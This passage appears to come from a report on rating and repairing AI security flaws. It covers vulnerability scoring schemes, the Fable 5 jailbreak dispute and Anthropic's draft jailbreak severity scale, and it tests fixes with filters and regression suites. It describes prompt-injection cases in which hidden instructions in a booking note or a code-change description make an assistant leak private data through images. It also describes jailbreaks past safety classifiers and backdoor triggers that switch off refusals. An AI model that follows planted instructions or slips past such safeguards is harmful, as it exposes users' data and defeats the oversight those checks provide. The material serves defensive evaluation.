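The prompt injection rule is quick to apply, but it ignores how sensitive the data is. A zero-click theft is critical whether it takes lunch menus or medical records. Other parts of Microsoft's scale do consider sensitivity. If someone can use a model's answers to reconstruct records from its training data, Microsoft rates the flaw important for confidential data, moderate for general data and low for public data. The reconstruction must also be sufficiently accurate, which rules out lucky guesses. Microsoft rates tampering with a model's training as critical if the model makes decisions about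 other users or shows them its output, and low if the effects reach only the attacker.

Some of the ratings reflect what is valuable to Microsoft. It rates copying a confidential model through its answers as "critical", but extracting another user's confidential input as only "important". A customer might reasonably rank them the other way. Extracting a system prompt is out of scope. The scale has no rating for the number of people at risk, although Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation and may classify unlisted flaws as it sees fit.

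OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has taken the opposite approach and built a longer formula. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), at version 0.8 in March 2026, starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to how much power the affected agent has. The analyst gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These include whether it acts without human approval, which tools it controls, how variable its behaviour is, whether it keeps memories between sessions and whether it can modify itself. The score is:

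AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

Here C is the CVSS score and F is the sum of the ten factors. T is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1.00 for weak protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

One of OWASP's examples is an agent that keeps using an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. The CVSS score is 8.7 and the factors add up to 8, so with T at 0.97 the agent's powers add 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97, or about 1.0. With weak protections, the final score is 9.7, which is critical. OWASP sets T almost as high for a proof of concept as for a real attack because many attacks on agents are written in plain language and attackers can use AI to turn a description into a working exploit.

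OWASP warns users not to average the scores or treat the difference between 9.4 and 9.7 as meaningful. It also tells them not to start from CVSS 3.1, so neither published EchoLeak score could be used, and someone would have to rescore the vulnerability first.

Strong protections can push the formula's result well below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. The 8.7 in the example would become 6.5. With strong protections, no flaw can score above 6.7 (0.67 times the maximum of 10), and OWASP's "high" band begins at 7.0. An analyst who overrates a company's filters could therefore reduce any critical flaw to medium. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and expects to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

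Unpredictable behaviour always raises an AIVSS score. This makes sense if the concern is that an agent may do something nobody tested, but less sense if an attacker needs the agent to follow instructions reliably. The formula has no separate term for the attack's measured success rate. Like CVSS, it also leaves out the number of people at risk, so the invented mail company would get the same score whether 30 or 300 mailboxes were exposed.

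AIVSS is more useful as a guide to where the danger comes from. In one OWASP example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 scores 7.1 under AIVSS because of the agent around it. OWASP recommends restricting such an agent's tools, memory and freedom to act, and says that patching the flaw alone will not materially reduce the risk. That is wrong for an ordinary bug, because a patch that removes the bug also removes its risk, however powerful the agent is. But it is good advice for prompt injection, which developers can reduce but not reliably eliminate.

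*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety, which needs an approach specific to each customer. Microsoft makes a similar distinction when it sets content issues aside. If someone steals a mailbox, the victim is its owner, and a team can count what was in it. When a jailbreak gets a model to explain something dangerous, the team has no stolen records to count, and the possible victims may have no connection with the product.

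## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

A severity rating based on stolen data or broken services has little to measure when someone jailbreaks a chatbot into explaining how to attack a water company's control system. That person hasn't read anyone else's messages, and the chatbot still works normally for every other customer.

CVSS is poorly suited to jailbreaks because its formula doesn't account for what the model wrote. An analyst who applied version 3.1 strictly would record no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which gives a score of 0 however easy the jailbreak is. A more generous analyst could argue that getting past the safeguards slightly damages the system's integrity. If the attack were as easy as EchoLeak, the score would then be 5.3 (3.9 for exploitability plus 1.4 for impact), which is medium. A jailbreak that produces a harmless limerick would get the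 same score as one that produces dangerous instructions.

A more useful measure of severity is what the jailbreak lets the user do that they couldn't do before. Somebody has to judge whether the output is correct, whether it would help an expert or only a beginner, and whether a search engine or another model would have supplied it anyway. In cybersecurity, the same output may also help defenders. In June 2026, a disagreement over these judgements kept Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days.

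### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone. To stop people from using it for hacking, Anthropic relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

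Within three days, researchers at Amazon had got past these safeguards and used Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and President Trump approved restrictions soon afterwards. This account comes from the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

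On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

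Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced a new classifier that day and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the government.

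### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X the day after the directive. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the administration reluctantly issued the directive only after Amodei declined. It wanted to lift the directive once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Sacks. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks dismissed Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, because he thought it let people operate a cyberweapon.

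Sacks was passing on what people inside and outside government had told him. Anthropic did not say in either of its June statements whether officials had made such a request, but it did say that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked Amodei to act without showing him much evidence. But by the time Anthropic published its 12 June statement, it had reviewed a written report that it believed to be the basis for the directive.

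The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the directive. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon at the time, after a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, questioned in a statement to CyberScoop whether security concerns were driving the decision (*Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). If officials had other reasons, the strength of their response is weak evidence of how severe they thought the jailbreak was.

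### What had the jailbreak unlocked?

Anthropic's main argument was that Fable 5 had done nothing for Amazon's researchers that weaker models couldn't do. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried that task on the same three models and five others (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5), and all eight produced the same demonstration.

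Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only on requests in the "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which the classifiers block as a precaution. It calls such jailbreaks minor. Jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful behaviour are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic privately showed her the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. Amazon's researchers had tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. The model at first refused to help, then complied with requests that Moussouris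 considers ordinary defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing patches. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Still, Anthropic chose her to read the report, and nobody chosen by the government or Amazon has published a competing assessment. The administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, but that label has no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

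The same script can fit both Moussouris's phrase "scripts that test the patches" and Anthropic's "code demonstrating how the relevant vulnerability could be exploited", though the first sounds more innocent. At the dental firm, a developer might write a script that logs in as the owner of appointment 20417 and requests appointment 20416. The script confirms that the ownership check works on a repaired server, but it fetches another patient's record from the server of a clinic that hasn't installed the update.

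People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the company was mainly worried about Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, so Amazon could reasonably report this as a failure of the safeguards. It is harder to judge whether the failure gave attackers anything new.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows only that these particular outputs were available elsewhere. The researchers had used known and planted vulnerabilities, and a test on bugs that weaker models can find doesn't show what a jailbroken Fable 5 would do with harder ones. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. To answer Sacks, Anthropic would need to try the same technique on bugs that only Mythos 5 can find. It stated that the technique had exposed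 no capability unique to Mythos, but published no results from such a test.

Nearly 150 security professionals sided with Anthropic and signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised the letter and had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, but most of the other signers had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore better evidence of how these models compare with others in daily use than of how severe this jailbreak was.

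*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the severity of this jailbreak is unresolved because there is no process for resolving it. Jailbreaks are too common for finding one to be an emergency. In April, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack and its variants and test it on other developers' models before recommending a response. Testing variants would have been particularly useful in this case because it could have shown whether the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic believed.

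### The repair, and what outsiders cannot check

Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

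The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, especially during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations needing this help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that a question to Fable 5 about published jailbreak research set off the classifier.

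Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement justified them. They also don't know how many attempts the 99% is based on, or how much the wording varied between attempts. At a block rate of exactly 99%, an attacker would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent tries, although Anthropic might notice the failures and suspend the account.

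Much of the other evidence is also private. Amazon's report and whatever evidence officials had when they issued the directive are unpublished, and CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is known through Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's account is more detailed than the administration's and has some outside support. But the most important claim, that the technique could not reach the model's more dangerous abilities, depends on Anthropic's own statement.

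### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In early July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors use the scale to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
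|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same (0) | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability (0) | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
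| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret (0) | Already public, or easy enough to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is about skill in hacking, whereas ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak that takes an expert prompter a week to carry out might produce an attack that impresses professional hackers, so it would rate high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If the model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker still needs the expertise to identify those two.

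The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an old method of attacking databases, is CJS-0 when it comes from common tutorials.

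Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so the scores can be added like logarithms, where adding means multiplying the numbers they represent. The total will reflect the combined risk if an extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by roughly the same factor.

Adding the scores treats a point as worth the same on each axis. Anthropic offers no data to support this, and in some cases it seems wrong. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes has a total of 4, as does one that scores 1 on all four. The first could help experts do severe damage, while the second gives a slight advantage to people who can find and use it with some effort.

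The draft allows for some of these cases because the calculated level is a minimum. Reviewers may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. One reason to raise it is that a single output, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software, is dangerous by itself. Another is that the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unrepaired findings.

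Reviewers can also raise the severity level when a fix is unlikely to come soon. Some companies had used the lack of a patch as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from their bounties, but Anthropic's draft treats it as a reason for more urgency. That makes more sense for anyone who might be attacked in the meantime.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is scored as zero, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time on dozens of tasks. This keeps reviewers from spending days on a jailbreak that produces only textbook information, but it also makes the first score the most important one to get right.

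### One vulnerability at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j, which a huge number of programs use to record their activity. Log4Shell let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model discovering it at that time, when no other tool or model could, and then a jailbroken model discovering it today.

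In the 2021 case, the capability gain is high because the attacker can get into a vast number of servers that nobody is defending. The other scores depend on the technique. If it worked only for this vulnerability, its breadth would be 0, and if it took months of specialist work to find, its discoverability would also be 0. The total could then look modest for one of the most serious software vulnerabilities ever found. Reviewers should use their power to raise the level in cases like this.

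Today, every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak. The capability gain is therefore 0, the assessment stops and the rating is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the rating fell because other tools can now do it too.

The falling rating doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, because that rule applies only within a single assessment. A new assessment starts with the tools available on its own date. A CJS rating therefore needs a date, and a company that relies on an old rating may spend time on a jailbreak that no longer matters.

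In the Fable 5 case, the scale gives opposite results depending on whose account the assessor accepts. According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything in the report, so the jailbreak would be CJS-0. If Sacks was right that the jailbreak gave access to Mythos's unrestricted abilities, the capability gain would be rated at or near the top. By using the scale, the two sides would have seen what they disagreed about, which might have been useful on 12 June, but they would still have needed the test on harder bugs to settle the disagreement.

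Anthropic also drafted the rule about zero capability gain within weeks of losing its best public model over a jailbreak. By the company's account, the rule would rate that jailbreak at zero. This is a good reason for people outside Anthropic to examine the rule closely, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

### The trouble with a moving baseline

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a good way to judge how much fixing it would help. If attackers can get the same answer from a model with no safeguards, blocking it in Fable 5 will mostly inconvenience Fable 5's users. But a reader could easily take CJS-0 to mean that the output is harmless, when an attack using Log4Shell, for example, can still do great damage to an unpatched server.

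The baseline can also lead every developer to dismiss the same jailbreak. Suppose three developers sell equally capable models, and one jailbreak gets each model to write the same dangerous attack. If each developer counts the other two models as existing tools, all three can report a capability gain of zero and leave the flaw unfixed. Anthropic's draft includes comparable "publicly deployed resources" in the baseline but does not specify whether a rival model counts if it also needs a jailbreak. It should not count. Anthropic's comparison in the Fable 5 case was more convincing because the company said other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass.

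A severity rating can rise as well as fall. If a jailbreak still works after the developer moves to a more capable model, the same prompt may let a user do much more. The developer needs to reassess the jailbreak for each new model and whenever a competitor's release changes the comparison.

A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability, and the same jailbreak gets the maximum score once someone posts it online. This is reasonable if the score is meant to show how soon attackers are likely to have the technique. But an attacker could still find the secret jailbreak independently. A reporter who keeps a jailbreak secret also gets a lower rating than one who publishes it at once, so a company that set rewards by CJS level would pay the first reporter less.

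The four axes also leave out whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Anthropic gives active attacks on power grids or banks as an example of its most severe class, so reviewers would presumably raise the level in such a case. Recording active use separately, as SSVC does for ordinary vulnerabilities, would be simpler.

Resilient Cyber points out another omission, which is what the jailbroken model can reach. The same technique is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. OWASP's AIVSS has factors for this. CNAS covers part of the gap in its own list of four axes:

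- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks are how dangerous the resulting content or behaviour is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

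Three of these axes are close to Anthropic's, but depth is new. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer and then stops working is much less useful to an attacker than one that keeps an agent working on a break-in for hours. The CJS scale could capture that difference only indirectly, perhaps as a higher capability gain. CNAS has not turned its axes into a score, so they can't yet be used to rank two jailbreaks.

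### Jailbreaks outside cybersecurity

The CJS scale covers only hacking, and it would be hard to extend to biological or chemical weapons. An assessor can test a supposed software exploit by running it on a spare machine, but nobody can responsibly test a weapon recipe by making the weapon. A specialist has to judge from the text whether the recipe would work and how much it adds to the published literature. Comparison with other models is also harder, because asking them for the same recipe produces more copies of dangerous instructions.

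Two published methods cover more subjects. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a programme that pays for AI jailbreaks, scores a technique from 0 to 10 based on how many models and vendors it affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the output is. One of its tests, on anthrax, measures how much technical content of certain kinds the answer contains. A finder needs at least 70% to submit the result for a bounty.

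0DIN's method is quick, and its score doesn't depend on who applies it or change when a competitor releases a better model. But counting technical details doesn't establish that they are correct, so a confidently written but useless recipe could score highly. The method also doesn't account for what people can already find elsewhere, so it could rate a textbook answer as dangerous.

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers eleven categories of hazard. It grades answers on "legitimization" and "enablement", roughly whether the answer makes the harmful act seem acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. Several language models, calibrated against human judgements, do the grading. The benchmark compared eight open-weight systems, with and without attacks, using only single prompts. Because it was built to compare systems, a triage team would have to adapt it to judge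 one reported jailbreak. The team could still find it useful to grade approval and practical help separately, because an answer can be offensive without helping anyone do harm.

### Developers grading their own jailbreaks

Anthropic would apply the CJS scale to jailbreaks of its own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to any developer grading jailbreaks of its own models. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak embarrasses them, so they have a reason to understate its severity. They often grade reports with rubrics that finders can't see. The rubrics also differ between companies, so a jailbreak in one company's top category may barely interest another. Gleave has found that developers listen to his reports but dispute the severity and set the repair schedule themselves.

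In Anthropic's biology programme, a jailbreak counts only if Anthropic decides, under its "sole criteria and discretion", that it reveals substantial harmful information. The company then sets the payment using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are. A finder whose report the company rejects has no way to check the decision. There may be a good reason to keep parts of the rubric private, since a precise list of what makes a weapon recipe valuable would help someone trying to write one.

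The public CJS draft, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave support, addresses some of this criticism. A finder can score her own jailbreak before submitting it, then ask which axis Anthropic scored differently. The floor prevents a manager from reducing an embarrassing "high" to a "medium" after the calculation. Finders can also dispute a rating in public, because Anthropic's cyber programme, unlike its biology programme, lets them publish once they have agreed on timing.

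But the floor protects less than it appears to, because a company that wanted a low rating could give a low score for capability gain at the start instead of lowering the total. It could do this by choosing easy test cases or a generous list of existing tools. A score of zero would end the assessment before anyone considered the other axes. The people best placed to notice would be those with access to the model, the comparison tests and the original report, and most of them work for the developer.

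It is practical for the developer to make the first assessment because it has the logs, can test the model with and without safeguards, and may need to act within hours. Vendors don't always give the lower severity score. Microsoft, for instance, scored EchoLeak higher than the US National Vulnerability Database did. In the Fable 5 case, the one outside expert known to have read the report agreed with the developer. The developer still has a conflict of interest, but these points suggest that disputed and serious cases need outside review more than other reports do.

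For the near term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish severity rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and that finders be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to sign the decision, and the company would include it in published totals. A company that regularly understated severity would then leave a public record of it. In the longer term, they want a third party to grade reports for all developers with one rubric.

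An appeal would have helped in June only if both sides had accepted the same expert and let that person see the evidence. The dispute was also between a developer and a government with its own interests. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency make the assessment. These agencies are more independent of Anthropic than an industry panel, but less independent of the administration, which is in a legal fight with the company.

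Resilient Cyber also raises concerns about who owns the scale. Outsiders may not trust a scale that the companies under assessment write and maintain, and nobody can compare ratings if every developer keeps its own. The newsletter favours moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP, though its writer acknowledges a bias as a founding member of the AIVSS project there.

So far, work on rating jailbreaks has stayed within the industry. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. Its criteria include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its rating could make their grades easier to compare, but it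 would still come from an organisation of the companies whose models it rates.

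## What counts as fixing a flaw in an AI system?

After rating a flaw, the company must decide what to change. The dental firm fixed its guessable web address by adding one check to one program. When a planted booking note makes the firm's assistant email the appointment book to a stranger, there are at least six places to intervene. Most possible changes make the attack harder or less harmful without removing its cause.

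### Where a fix can be made

The table compares the options for a product that runs on the company's own servers. The times are rough estimates and don't include approval, which can take longer than the work.

| Place | Speed | What the change stops | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Hours to weeks | The bug, every time | Usually little |
| An agent's permissions and outgoing routes | Hours to days | One kind of harm, even when an attacker has misled the model | Every legitimate use of the permission or route |
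| Filters around the model | A day to a few weeks | The reported technique and close relatives | Harmless requests that look similar |
| System prompt | Minutes to hours | Some wordings of the attack | Answers in unrelated conversations |
| Further training | Weeks to months | Much of a bad tendency, but rarely all of it | Other abilities, and some harmless requests |
| Withdrawal of the feature | Minutes | Everything that depends on the feature | The feature, for everyone |

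A code fix is the most reliable kind, but it can take months to arrive when the code runs on customers' own devices. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes to Linux, which Android is built on, took to reach Android's own versions of that code. The median was 21.5 days for the monthly versions and 181 days for Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases. A company that hosts its own chatbot can update it for all users at once.

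Filters are usually small separate models, so a company can retrain one without touching the main model. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the security company Sangfor does this. Its staff used to need 40 to 90 hours to prepare its filter for a new threat. An automated system now takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. It starts from at least 30 examples and writes about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless, so that the filter doesn't learn to block a whole subject or style of writing.

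Filters also use computing power and refuse some legitimate requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased computing use by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The new version adds much less computing and refuses 0.05%, or 500 exchanges per million instead of 3,800.

A change to the system prompt is quick to make but a weak fix, because the model may still follow the attacker's text. Telling the dental assistant to ignore commands in booking notes would probably stop some planted notes but not others.

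Retraining the main model is slow and expensive. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, point out that the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining can also miss the underlying flaw. *Patcher* (2026) deals with models in which someone has planted a hidden trigger that switches off refusals. If the developer corrects only the reported prompt, the trigger can still produce unsafe answers to other prompts.

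### How GitHub closed a leak in Copilot Chat

In June 2025 a researcher at the security firm Legit Security found that a stranger could steal private code through Copilot Chat, GitHub's AI assistant for programmers. The stranger could hide instructions in the description of a proposed change to a project. When another user asked Copilot about the change, it would follow those instructions with that user's access. As with EchoLeak, the stolen text would leak through images in the assistant's answer, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*.

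GitHub already blocked images from outside websites, but the researcher found a way to fetch them through GitHub's own image relay. A year earlier, GitHub had fixed a similar leak in the VS Code version of Copilot Chat by blocking images from untrusted sites, as Willison described in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. This time it stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images, and it reported the vulnerability fixed as of 14 August.

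Switching off images, like Anthropic's repair after the alphabet attack, closed the route the data had taken but did not make the model any better at recognising a planted instruction. Ordinary code enforces the restriction, so an attacker cannot get around it by rewording the hidden comment.

Switching off images does not prevent two other harms that Legit Security had demonstrated, though GitHub may have dealt with them separately. Copilot had recommended a malicious software package, and it had produced a link that carried private data when the user clicked it. The restriction also blocked every legitimate image.

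OpenAI offers a broader restriction of this kind as an option called Lockdown Mode, which limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and personal accounts began to get it in June. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, and it removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out. Even with the mode on, a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong, and data may still escape through connected apps, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*.

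### Checking that a fix works

The team should first rerun the reported attack, under the recorded conditions, on both the old version and the repaired one. If the attack now fails on the old version too, something else has changed, and the test can't show whether the repair works.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. Suppose the team makes n independent tries on the repaired version and the attack never works. The 95% upper bound on its success rate, p, is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

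(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 tries, p is about 1%, and with 20 tries it is about 14%. For n tries, p is approximately 3/n, so a team that wants a bound of 0.1%, perhaps because attackers can retry easily, needs about 3,000 tries without a success.

The next step is to try variants of the reported attack, because a repair may block only the finder's demonstration. This happens often with ordinary software. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI attacker succeeded in 31% to 47% of runs, depending on the model, against patches that had already blocked the original exploit.

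The team also has to measure how much a fix harms legitimate use. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests for this as well as for harmful variants of the original request. For each harmful request that a model had answered, it includes 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. It also includes ten harmless requests, five with the same structure as the original and five that reuse its alarming words. The paper tests four ways of adjusting a model's internal activity so that it refuses, using four small open models.

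On one Llama model, a method called CAST raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 31% to about 82%. But the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 97% to 71%. A team that checked only the model's score on a general knowledge test would have missed this, because that score fell by just 0.07 points.

Some repairs do much less damage than others that are equally effective. In tests on a Gemma model, two methods each made the model refuse about 87% of the harmful requests. The model still answered 87% of the harmless requests with one method, but only 28% with the other. These methods may behave differently on the largest models, but any company can run this kind of comparison before choosing a repair.

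Finally, the team should keep the case as a regression test, to be run again whenever the model, the filters or the system prompt changes. The team should add the variants and harmless requests to the test too, and keep some of them out of training. Otherwise, a filter could pass just by having learned the test.

### Why 300 failures don't stop a determined attacker

The 1% bound assumes that every try is independent and has the same chance of success. An attacker who changes the wording after each refusal breaks both assumptions, because each try depends on what they learned from the last one and may be more likely to work. Three hundred failures with one wording are weak evidence about a different wording. Once the attacker finds a wording that works, they can reuse it, so their success rate may jump from almost nothing to 90%.

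*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set AI attackers against AI defenders of ordinary software. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so 115 out of 117 is not the failure rate of independent patches. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot also can't read its filters the way this attacker read the patch. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the failure of the original exploit as proof that the flaw is fixed.

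A more useful test is to have skilled people attack the repaired system and record how long they take to break it. When Cunningham and colleagues did this with Anthropic's older filters, testers found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against a redesigned filter, after 100 hours. The testers reported their own hours, and a single jailbreak is little evidence, but hours of work describe an attacker's difficulty better than a percentage does.

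### Can a company fix jailbreaks one at a time?

Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit the usual cycle of reporting and repair. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, wrote that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. In 2025 Kotsovinos and Flynn called for "long-term, model-wide safety training" to deal with harmful content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the need for long-term effort, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

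The experiment that best supports them is in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. A language model wrote many similar attacks, which the researchers used to retrain a filter. The success rate of new attacks using the same techniques fell by 99.6%. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the filter had seen other ciphers, it fell by 93.6%. The retrained filter refused few additional harmless requests. But the researchers chose the altered versions themselves, and nobody studied the retrained filter and tried to beat it.

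Later evidence from real use supports this. Ming and colleagues, several of whom work for Sangfor, report that the company's automated system closed 14 of 15 new threats in two months without staff having to take over. Piet and colleagues studied filters using jailbreaks that people had shared online in 2023. A filter trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A filter retrained every week on its own past judgements missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly blocked 0.1% of harmless requests. The researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the filter, which is the easier case.

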